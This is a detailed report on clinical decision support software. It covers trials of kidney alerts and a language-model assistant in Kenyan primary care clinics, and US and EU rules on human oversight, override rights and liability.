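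The trial included 6,030 adults at six American hospitals. For half of the patients, the software recorded alerts without displaying them. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group and 20.9% of those whose alerts were hidden had died, needed dialysis or developed more severe acute kidney injury. The relative risk was 1.02, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.93 to 1.13, so any overall benefit was probably small.

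Deaths followed a different pattern at the four teaching hospitals, which train doctors, than at the two non-teaching hospitals.

| Hospitals | Deaths with alerts | Deaths without alerts | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four teaching | 213 (7.9%) | 232 (9.0%) | 0.89 (0.74–1.06) |
| Two non-teaching | 59 (15.6%) | 33 (8.6%) | 1.82 (1.22–2.72) |
| All six | 272 (8.9%) | 265 (8.9%) | – |

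Wilson and colleagues give several reasons to take the deaths seriously. If alerts had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance only about three times in 1,000. Adjusting for how ill the patients were at the start reduced the relative risk to 1.58, which is still an increase. The non-teaching hospitals' death rate without alerts was also not unusually low, since 8.6% of similar patients there died two years before the trial.

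But the researchers had planned to compare individual hospitals, and they grouped them into teaching and non-teaching hospitals only after seeing the results. They also examined many other subgroups. In 20 independent comparisons, at least one result this extreme would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The finding is also based on 92 deaths at two hospitals, which may differ from the other four in many ways besides teaching.

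The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. A rise from 8.6% to 15.6% would mean one extra death for every 14 patients with alerts. Yet across all six hospitals, the alerts raised the share of patients with an order for a fluid drip by only about 4 percentage points, and the share with a urine test by 2. Such small changes in care seem unlikely to have caused so many deaths, unless the alerts changed care far more at the two non-teaching hospitals or in ways the researchers did not measure.

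The researchers could not find what caused the deaths. They had suspected that doctors were giving too much fluid, but adjusting for fluids did not explain the deaths, and neither did adjusting for drugs, kidney consultations, the type of clinician who saw the alert or the number of other alerts. They suggest that the pop-up may have distracted clinicians from more important work or led them to do something unnecessary. Larger hospitals may also have had better systems for catching the resulting mistakes.

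Wilson and colleagues call these results "hypothesis generating" and warn against attributing them to the hospitals' non-teaching status. They also write, more strongly, that the assumption of minimal risk "proved incorrect". That assumption was part of the reason the hospitals could enrol patients without asking for their consent. NephJC (2021), an online journal club for kidney specialists, also questioned whether future trials should treat alerts as minimal-risk. The deaths are a good reason for later trials to monitor mortality at each hospital, but they do not prove that kidney alerts kill patients.

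### Later evidence on kidney alerts

The research group next tested an alert with a specific recommendation. In Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023), *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, the alert encouraged doctors to stop three classes of drug that may harm injured kidneys: anti-inflammatory painkillers, certain blood pressure drugs and proton pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid. The trial included 5,060 patients with acute kidney injury (AKI) at four hospitals.

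Doctors stopped at least one of the drugs within 24 hours for 61.1% of patients with alerts and 55.9% of those without. Death, dialysis or worsening AKI occurred in 23.1% of patients with alerts and 25.3% of those without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among patients with alerts, 10.0% died, compared with 11.2% of those without, but this difference could also be due to chance. The trial tested a different alert, so its results cannot explain the deaths at the two non-teaching hospitals.

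The alert seemed to help patients taking proton pump inhibitors, since 27% of those with alerts had one of the bad outcomes, compared with 31% of those without. But the researchers estimated that stopping the drug accounted for only about a tenth of that benefit. The alert made little difference with painkillers, perhaps because doctors stopped them for 79% of patients without an alert.

*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no reduction in deaths with alerts. Acute kidney injury was less likely to worsen in patients with alerts, but they received more dialysis. The extra dialysis could reflect earlier recognition of patients who needed it or unnecessary treatment of some patients.

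Study design affects how useful these alerts appear. The introduction to *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* cites ten nonrandomized studies, seven of which reported better patient outcomes, and three randomized trials with less favourable results. Many nonrandomized studies compare patients before and after a hospital introduces an alert, so the benefit they attribute to the alert may come from other improvements in care over the same period.

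### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a private company, runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. Penda added a language model called AI Consult to its record system in 2024 and later changed how the model worked.

| | 2024 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
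| When it ran | When the clinician pressed a button | Automatically, as the clinician wrote notes |
| Form of the advice | Text in a format the clinician chose, from a full consultation to a short summary | Suggestions with a green, yellow or red signal |
| Underlying model | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, May 2025 release |
| Main study | Review of 1,469 records | Randomized trial |

A button-activated system gives clinicians advice only when they ask for it. They used the 2024 version in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations (46.8%) from July to September 2024. A clinician who sees no problem has little reason to press the button, so this design is poorly suited to catching problems that clinicians miss.

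The later version checked every consultation in which it was switched on. It showed green if the model found no problem, yellow for a minor problem and red for a critical one. Its instructions defined each level and included examples. The graded alerts were intended to direct attention to the most serious problems, but the clinician could ignore the advice even after a red alert.

### Harmful and helpful advice in 1,469 records

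In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) reviewed a random sample of consultations from those three months in 2024. They included only consultations in which the clinician had chosen the full format. Thirty trained physicians compared the clinician's first notes with the model's advice and the final notes. One physician reviewed each record, and a second checked about a tenth.

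Reviewers found harmful recommendations in 115 of the 1,469 responses (7.8%). They considered 37 of these a major safety concern and 78 a minor one. The most common problem was recommending unsuitable drugs, followed by failing to mention an important possible diagnosis. In one case, a clinician followed bad advice and prescribed an inappropriate antibiotic. Another clinician rejected an unsafe suggestion, reached the correct diagnosis and referred the patient.

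Nearly all the responses (1,455) at least mostly agreed with local guidelines. Only 14 did not, so at least 101 of the 115 harmful responses must have been among those that agreed. A clinic that checked only for agreement with guidelines would have missed most of the harmful advice.

The model also invented or misread facts in 50 responses (3.4%). In one, it read "FGC", the clinician's abbreviation for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. Wrongly expanded abbreviations also appeared in the emergency discharge trial, where clinicians often missed them.

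Clinicians fully adopted the harmful advice in 25 cases and partly adopted it in 42. They had written their own notes before seeing the advice, so making an initial assessment did not always prevent them from following it. Penda's follow-up checks found no patients who were worse off as a result.

In 118 records, the model's advice also reduced a risk to the patient that was present in the clinician's first notes, fully in 67 cases and partly in 51. (The abstract mistakenly describes all 118 as fully resolved.) For example, a clinician had diagnosed only a runny nose in a 25-year-old woman, but the model flagged signs of anaemia in her blood test, and the clinician added anaemia to the notes.

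The percentages depend on the denominator.

| Finding | Records | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice at least partly adopted | 67 | 115 harmful responses | 58% |
| Harmful advice at least partly adopted | 67 | All 1,469 records | 4.6% |
| Existing risk fully or partly reduced | 118 | All 1,469 records | 8.0% |
| Existing risk fully or partly reduced | 118 | 547 first notes with a safety concern | 22% |
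| Existing risk fully or partly reduced | 118 | 666 records with a risk, by a later question | 18% |

The last two rows differ because the review form had two questions about risk. In answer to one, reviewers identified safety concerns in 547 of the first notes. When asked in the other whether the model had reduced the initial risk, they answered "yes" for 118 records, "no" for 548 and "no risk" for 803. The "yes" and "no" answers add up to 666, not 547.

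The paper's other counts suggest an explanation. The 548 seem to consist of 420 cases in which the clinician continued with a risky plan, the 115 with harmful advice, and 13 in which the clinician introduced a new risk without prompting from the model. Excluding the last two groups leaves 538 records with an initial risk, which is close to 547.

### Why clinicians seemed to prefer harmful advice

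Agweyu and colleagues conclude from the 58% and the 22% that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice. The 22% slightly understates the use of helpful advice, because it includes risks for which the model may have offered no useful advice. The model gave helpful guidance in 362 of the 420 cases in which the clinician continued with a risky plan. Counting only those cases and the 118 successes, clinicians used helpful advice about 25% of the time, still far below the 58% for harmful advice.

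But clinicians may have "adopted" the harmful advice without choosing it, by leaving their plans unchanged. The researchers re-examined the cases with major safety concerns and found that most involved omissions, such as the model endorsing an incorrect treatment already in the clinician's notes. Using helpful advice, by contrast, meant changing the plan. Clinicians made no change in response to the model in 62% of all consultations, so reluctance to change plans could explain part of the gap. The re-examination did not cover the minor concerns, which were twice as common.

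This difference affects which safeguard would help. A warning to distrust the software might stop a clinician from adding a bad drug. It would do little for a clinician who has already made a mistake that the software's advice then supports, and who needs an independent check.

The review had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether patients did better with the tool than without it. It also relied on written notes, so the reviewers could have credited the model with changes that clinicians had already planned but not yet recorded when they read the advice.

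### The 2025 trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of the later version at the same 16 clinics. The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers to work with the tool (52) or without it (51). They randomized officers rather than patients because an officer who had learned from the tool's advice would still use that knowledge when treating patients without it.

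From April to July 2025, 9,691 patients took part. The main analysis covered 9,347 of them, excluding people the researchers could not reach and consultations in which the patient might have been counted in the wrong group. Research assistants phoned patients after 3 and 14 days. Doctors who did not know which group a patient was in then decided whether treatment had failed, for example because the patient had returned with the same symptoms or needed emergency care.

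Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the adjusted result appears to favour it, with an odds ratio below 1 (0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

### How both results can be true

The raw rates combine patients from all the clinics, whereas the adjusted odds ratio accounts for differences between clinics and between officers. The adjustment matters because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585.

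Suppose that there are only two clinics and that treatment fails more often at the first, perhaps because its patients are more seriously ill.

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic 1 | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) | 0.74 |
| Clinic 2 | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) | 0.75 |
| Both | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) | 1.28 |

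The tool reduces failures at both clinics, but the combined failure rate is higher with it because most of the patients treated with it attend the clinic where treatment fails more often. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Comparing patients within each clinic gives an odds ratio of about 0.75.

The trial paper does not explain the reversal in its figures, but uneven enrolment is a plausible cause. The tool appeared to reduce failures at 14 of the 16 clinics, although the results for individual clinics were very uncertain. Differences between officers could also contribute, since one officer with many failures can greatly affect the raw rate.

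The trial did not show that the tool works, because the confidence interval for the odds ratio includes 1, the value for no effect. The researchers estimate that the tool leads to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the true effect could plausibly range from 13 fewer to one more. They had designed the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, or 10 fewer failures per 1,000.

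### Better notes and an unexplained change in diabetes records

An expert panel rated notes from 2,000 consultations. Officers with the tool were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan, with odds about 1.7 times as high for each. The researchers regard this as strong evidence of better care. Better patient outcomes would be stronger evidence, because officers could copy the model's suggestions into their notes, and a reviewer may rate a copied treatment plan highly even if the officer did not carry it out.

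The tool made no clear difference to whether officers prescribed antibiotics correctly or diagnosed high blood pressure. Officers with the tool classed fewer patients as at risk of type 2 diabetes. The researchers suggest that the model had recognised some patients as already having diabetes, so they were recorded with that diagnosis instead of as "at risk". If so, the notes became more accurate. But the same pattern could arise if the model wrongly labelled people as diabetic, as happened to the man in London. Telling these explanations apart would require checking the patients' blood sugar results and earlier records.

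### Red alerts that clinicians did not follow

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40 and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 195 cases, partly followed it in 573 and did not follow it in 232. The panel judged 716 of the clinicians' 1,000 decisions unjustified.

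The 71.6% is a share of all 1,000 decisions, not just of the rejections. Even if all 232 complete rejections were unjustified, at least 484 decisions to follow the advice fully or in part were unjustified too. Most of these were probably partial adoptions in which the clinician left out something important. An alert log that recorded only "accepted" or "overridden" would not have shown this problem.

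Clinicians rejected a lot of sound advice. The panel rated only 82 of the 1,000 responses neutral or worse, so at least 150 of the 232 complete rejections (about two-thirds) were of advice it considered safe. The true share could be much higher. If clinicians had rejected advice at random, about 213 of the 232 rejections would have been of safe advice.

Some of these decisions may have been more reasonable than they looked. Agweyu and colleagues found in the 2024 review that the model sometimes recommended tests or drugs the clinics did not have, and that poorly suited advice reduced clinicians' trust in the model. An officer might also have known that a patient could not afford a test without writing this down.

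Penda could make red alerts harder to dismiss, but the hard-stop trial shows that this can be dangerous. If clinicians had to follow every red alert, they would accept the 42 unsafe or inappropriate recommendations along with the 918 safe ones. Clinicians could still refuse if they were required to give a reason, or to call a senior colleague in the most dangerous cases. The Penda trial did not test either option. It also did not compare graded alerts with plain text, so it does not show whether the colours helped.

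The panel judged whether the advice was safe, not whether the clinician had made a critical mistake that deserved a red alert, so the 91.8% is not the alerts' positive predictive value. A suggestion to repeat a normal blood pressure reading, for example, could be safe and still be a false alarm. The review of red alerts also does not measure how often the model displayed green when the notes contained a dangerous error, which could falsely reassure a clinician.

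### Why the trial cannot exclude rare harm

During the trial, 27 patients' hospital admissions and six deaths were reported as serious adverse events. Independent reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. In the researchers' later comparison, 14 patients in the group with the tool and 17 in the group without it had been admitted or had died. The adjusted odds ratio was again 0.77, with a confidence interval of 0.30 to 1.94, so the tool could have reduced the odds of a serious event by 70% or nearly doubled them.

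Even if the tool seriously harmed none of its 4,693 patients in the analysis, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1 in 1,600. Penda's clinics recorded 78,366 consultations in three months of 2024. If consultations continued at that pace and the tool ran in every one, a rate of 1 in 1,600 would mean about 200 seriously harmed patients a year.

This calculation assumes that the reviewers would have recognised any harm the tool caused. A wrong drug suggestion appears in the record, but a missed diagnosis after a green signal could look like an ordinary human error. Some harms may also have appeared after the 14-day follow-up. The trial excluded patients who needed immediate emergency treatment, for whom bad advice might have been most dangerous.

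The researchers wrote in the paper's abstract that the tool "was safe", but in the discussion they cautioned against treating the lack of a difference between the groups as proof of equal safety. They had considered extending the trial, but simulations suggested that detecting a modest difference in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients, and they decided against it because of the cost and practical difficulties.

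## What laws and courts expect of the human reviewer

In the Kenyan trial, reviewers judged most of the clinicians' responses to red alerts unjustified. Laws in the United States and the European Union still rely on clinicians to check software recommendations. In the United States, whether a clinician can check the advice helps determine whether the government regulates the software.

### When American law exempts decision support

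The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision support from the legal definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on the exemption, explains the four conditions that software must meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
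2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as test results or treatment guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The conditions are set by law, and the guidance is the FDA's non-binding interpretation of them. The agency revised its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced that revision with the current version on 29 January.

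According to Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, the FDA relaxed its reading of the third condition to more explicitly allow software that offers a single recommendation. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A clinician who sees only one option on the screen has no alternatives to compare it with, so the fourth condition matters more.

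The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by describing the software's purpose, its inputs, and how they built and tested it. The output should also point out missing or unexpected patient data. In one of the agency's examples, software that lists treatments for kidney failure qualifies because it identifies the guidelines it uses and shows how the patient matches them. Another program, which ranks treatments for depression, does not qualify, partly because users cannot read the full reports of the studies behind the ranking.

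| Software | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Drug interaction and allergy warnings | Exempt if clinicians can review the basis |
| Reminders to order a regular blood test for people with diabetes | Exempt if clinicians can review the basis |
| Estimate of future heart disease risk from smoking, blood pressure and similar facts | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules |
| The same estimate for the next 24 hours | Device |
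| Alarm for sepsis or stroke | Device |
| Detection of abnormal rhythms from a heart tracing | Device |
| Recommendations to patients instead of professionals | Device |

The legal test is whether clinicians can review the advice, and developers do not have to show that clinicians catch errors. The FDA says only that some developers may need to test how people use the product. Some pathologists followed a tumour-counting program's wrong estimates even though they had an explanation in front of them.

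The exemption works least well for missing alerts, because doctors cannot review the basis of a recommendation that never appears.

### Urgent decisions

The FDA does not consider software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" to meet the fourth condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the advice. The agency adds that automation bias increases when people must act urgently. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA previously considered urgency under the third condition and still has not defined "time-critical".

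The FDA's examples give only a rough idea of how urgent a task must be to rule out the exemption. Software does not qualify if it predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours, or if it uses hourly pulse and oxygen readings to warn of deterioration. But the FDA also treats software as time-critical if it uses daily readings to predict hospital admission for heart failure, even though the admission might be days away.

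A sepsis alert like those in the hospital studies appears to count as a regulated device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* lists review before sale, labelling and manufacturing standards among the requirements for devices. These give somebody outside the hospital a chance to find a fault before patients are at risk, but they do not give the nurse who receives the alert any more time.

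The FDA is considering a different approach to medical devices that use generative AI. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes a discussion paper of 18 August 2026 in which the agency proposes to judge these devices by how autonomously they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. It might evaluate them through a process similar to physician credentialing. The agency also questions whether telling patients to "talk to your doctor" makes a product's advice any less directive, and accepts that some users will not recognise wrong answers.

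The paper is a consultation and creates no new duties. Patients, health care providers and manufacturers had sent the FDA hundreds of comments by early November, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

### Human oversight in the European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a requirement for regulated software, whereas in the United States the possibility of review can help exempt software from regulation. The requirement applies to systems the act classes as high-risk, which include many AI-enabled medical devices. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, providers (the companies that develop or sell a system) must make it possible for the people overseeing it to:

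- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard or override its output;
- intervene or halt it safely.

The text published by activeMind.legal mentions a "stop" button or similar procedure for the last of these. The version on artificialintelligenceact.eu also requires the measures to be proportionate to the system's risks and level of autonomy. A program that acts on its own may therefore need stronger controls than one that shows a doctor a list of possible diagnoses.

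A provider can supply an override button and a warning about automation bias without making clinicians better at noticing errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis from 2025, argues that the act's requirement to make reviewers aware of the bias is hard to enforce, and that the act divides responsibility unevenly between providers and the organisations that use their systems. The act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and working conditions as causes of the bias. For example, a software company can warn doctors about over-reliance, but only the hospital can reduce their patient load.

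An inspector would also struggle to prove that a doctor was unaware of the bias when making a particular decision. It would be easier to measure how often users in a test detect known errors.

### When the European duties begin

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* gives the old and new dates.

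| Software | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices and diagnostic tests | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |

The date can depend on how the law classifies a product. IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"*, which describes the European Parliament's amendments of March 2026, notes that the stand-alone group may include some medical devices.

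The Parliament had also proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the AI Act. According to Team-NB's *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules*, the act's requirements would then have applied to manufacturers through the medical device regulations. The final law kept the existing arrangement, so manufacturers must comply with the act directly as well as with those regulations. Team-NB, which represents the bodies that certify medical devices, warns that even the extra year may be too short for authorities to approve certifiers under the act.

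A high-risk system that is on the market before the relevant date does not have to comply until its design changes significantly, according to Modulos, a company that sells compliance software. A system used by a public authority must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design has not changed. A diagnostic program that goes on sale in July 2028 could therefore stay in use at a private clinic for years without meeting Article 14, though the doctors who use it would still owe their patients ordinary professional care.

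### A bill to protect clinicians who override

The ability to override a decision support system is of limited use to a nurse who fears punishment for using it. The U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (2025), a bill that has not become law, addresses this problem. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced it on 9 October 2025, and the Senate referred it to its health committee. It was still there in June 2026, according to Modern Action's *Contact Congress about S. 2997*.

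The bill defines an override as a decision contrary to the software's output. Employers that use AI or other clinical decision support would have to let health care professionals override the output in a timely manner when they judge it appropriate for the patient. Employers could not dismiss, demote, discipline or otherwise penalise someone for overriding it. The protection would extend to staff at health insurers who decide whether a plan will cover a treatment.

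Employers would also have to train staff on how the software was developed, where it may be biased and when an override is appropriate. Each employer would need a committee that meets at least every three months and has at least as many non-managers as managers. Retaliation could cost an employer up to $76,987 per violation, or $769,870 for repeat violations.

A hard stop that no clinician could override would probably conflict with the bill. It is less clear whether a block that lifts after a call to a pharmacist, like the warfarin alert in the Pennsylvania trial, allows a timely override. The answer would affect patients like the four whose treatment the alert delayed and those it protected from a dangerous drug combination.

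The bill would also require employers' policies to prohibit sharing data on how often an identifiable clinician follows or rejects the software's advice. This could stop managers from using override rates to rank staff, but could also make it harder to train software with the clinician scores that Singh and colleagues propose. Hospitals could still review how the software performs.

The prohibition has an exception for malpractice cases, so a clinician might be safe from dismissal after an override but still have the record of it appear in court. The bill's employment protections also do not help clinicians who follow wrong advice because they have no time to check it.

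The case for the bill rests partly on the claim that clinicians are often unable to override software, which Senator Markey's office makes in *Senator Markey Introduces Legislation Requiring Human Oversight of Health Care Decisions* (2025). This is a politician's claim, not a survey result. Hospital logs show prescribers dismissing more than 90% of drug alerts in some systems, so many clinicians can override at least these alerts. But the logs do not record whether a nurse felt able to reject a sepsis score, or whether a reviewer at an insurance company could approve a treatment the software had denied. A useful survey would have separate questions on whether the software permits an override and whether staff expect trouble for using it.

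### How courts have assigned responsibility

Michelle Mello and Neel Guha at Stanford examined 51 malpractice cases in which patients alleged physical injury from AI or other software. Most involved defective or malfunctioning software, sometimes because a hospital had failed to update it, according to an article by Kusterbeck for Relias Media, a medical publisher. Other patients accused physicians of negligently using software to make decisions, such as whether to screen for a disease. Some argued that the physician should have ignored a wrong recommendation.

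Guha told Kusterbeck that courts were treating AI much like traditional software. The 51 cases cannot show how often software injures patients, because most injuries never lead to a lawsuit. The cases are also based on allegations, so the number of claims against physicians is not the number of physicians found negligent.

A doctor can face a claim for rejecting software's advice as well as for following it. Dean Sittig, a biomedical informatics professor whom Kusterbeck interviewed, points out that software keeps good records of its findings. The patient's lawyer can later find a correct diagnosis that the software suggested and the doctor ignored or never saw. If the doctor followed a wrong suggestion, the lawyer can argue that the doctor relied too much on the software.

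Sittig recommends that hospitals measure each tool's sensitivity and specificity on their own patients. A doctor could then explain why it was reasonable to follow or reject the tool's advice. A court would also need to know how common the disease was, because that affects what share of the tool's alerts are correct.

Prictor analyses how Australian law would treat the case of the patient who died after taking two beta-blockers, including several claims the patient's estate could make.

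| Claim | Against | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Clinician | A court would probably find a breach of duty |
| Breach of contract | Clinician | Liability is likely for similar reasons |
| Lack of due care under consumer law | Clinician | A breach is likely if the clinician was negligent |
| Negligence | Software developer | Harder, because the estate must first prove that the developer owed the patient a duty of care |

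In the negligence claim against the clinician, the court would ask whether the clinician should have known to check the patient's medication record. It would consider how likely the software was to have such a fault, how likely harm was without a check, and how much work the check would take. In this scenario the check was easy because the record listed the drug the patient was already taking.

The clinician could argue that respected colleagues accept reliance on decision support software as competent practice. Prictor thinks this defence would probably fail, because few experts would defend absolute reliance and because the software is known to malfunction. Prictor's evidence includes a survey of chief medical information officers by Wright and colleagues. The survey suggests that hospitals are familiar with faults, but not that any one recommendation is likely to be faulty.

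The same reasoning might favour a doctor who missed a problem because an alert failed to appear. Checking every patient for every test the software might have failed to flag is a much larger burden than reading a list of drugs before adding one, although doctors remain responsible for knowing about routine care. A court might also consider whether the hospital knew about the failure.

Prictor's scenario deliberately leaves out the hospital's liability. This is a large omission, since hospitals choose the software, install updates and decide how many patients each clinician sees. The 51 American cases show that patients bring claims over failures such as missed updates.

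### Whether the duty is fair

In *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, Gitau (2026) defends human oversight as an ethical commitment. On this view, software should support the clinician's judgement, and an expert should keep the authority to decide and responsibility for the decision. Patients can ask a doctor to explain a decision, and a doctor who must answer for a mistake has a reason to look for it.

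Philip Gorelick, a neurologist quoted by Kusterbeck, gives the example of a patient with early sepsis whom software marks as safe to discharge. An experienced emergency physician may notice that the patient looks unwell, which is information the software lacks. If the law stopped expecting doctors to act on such observations, it would weaken a safeguard that can catch errors in the data.

Holding reviewers responsible for an error is fair only if they have a real chance to find it. Gitau acknowledges that time pressure and the apparent authority of approved software encourage automation bias. Pathologists who leave routine cells to a program may also lose some of the skill they need to recognise its mistakes. Prictor, whose analysis otherwise places much of the legal risk on clinicians, calls it an "alarming" consequence that they must guard against the system meant to help them.

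If doctors at the two Saudi hospitals in the earlier study of alert logs spent one minute checking each drug alert, they would add more than three minutes to the average inpatient order. To comply with a rule requiring a careful check of every alert, hospitals would need either many more doctors or far fewer alerts.

Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economics institute in Germany, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea". In the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, he adds that people do not always judge an algorithm's decisions well, partly because they cannot see how it reached them. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* favours a proposal by the researcher Green that would not rely on individual overseers. Institutions would instead have to justify and evaluate a system before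 using it, with democratic review and approval.

The two views conflict less over errors that a clinician can detect quickly. A doctor who prescribes a second beta-blocker without reading the medication list has skipped a reasonable check. The doctors at the Brigham had no comparable way to discover the fault in the lead-testing rule. The hospital could have found it by testing the rule or counting its alerts, so it makes sense to give the hospital the duty to look for such faults.

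Gitau proposes several ways to make individual review more active, including confidence levels, screens that make disagreement easy, and a requirement that clinicians document their approval before a recommendation enters the record. But if a hospital adds a confirmation box without giving clinicians time to read the notes, the main effect of the documentation requirement may be to produce evidence against them.

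### Why error reports are incomplete

According to PolicyRisk, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving medical devices to the FDA, usually within 30 days, or within five for urgent matters. Hospitals also have reporting duties. These rules apply to devices, so they don't cover much of the software described here. Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), another law firm's analysis, explains that exempt decision support software does not have to meet the FDA's requirements before or after it goes on sale.

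The thyroid and lead reminders that failed at the Brigham resemble the examples of exempt software in the FDA's guidance. A hospital can record such a failure in its own safety system or publish a case report, as the Brigham's investigators did, but a count of reports to the FDA could miss it.

Even with a regulated device, people report an error only if they notice it and connect it to the software. Missing alerts often go unnoticed, and other failures look like human mistakes. A database of staff errors might record the London patient's false diabetes diagnosis without mentioning the language model that wrote the summary. A clinician who spots a bad recommendation may override it without reporting it.

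The number of reports also depends on how attentive the staff are. A hospital that checks its software carefully may report more errors than one that has worse software but rarely checks it. Like the published case reports, these counts lack a denominator.

These gaps could matter more for generative AI. In its August 2026 paper, the FDA asked whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. User reports alone would be a weak basis for that policy. Hospitals could also check a random sample of the software's outputs, including outputs that no clinician had complained about.
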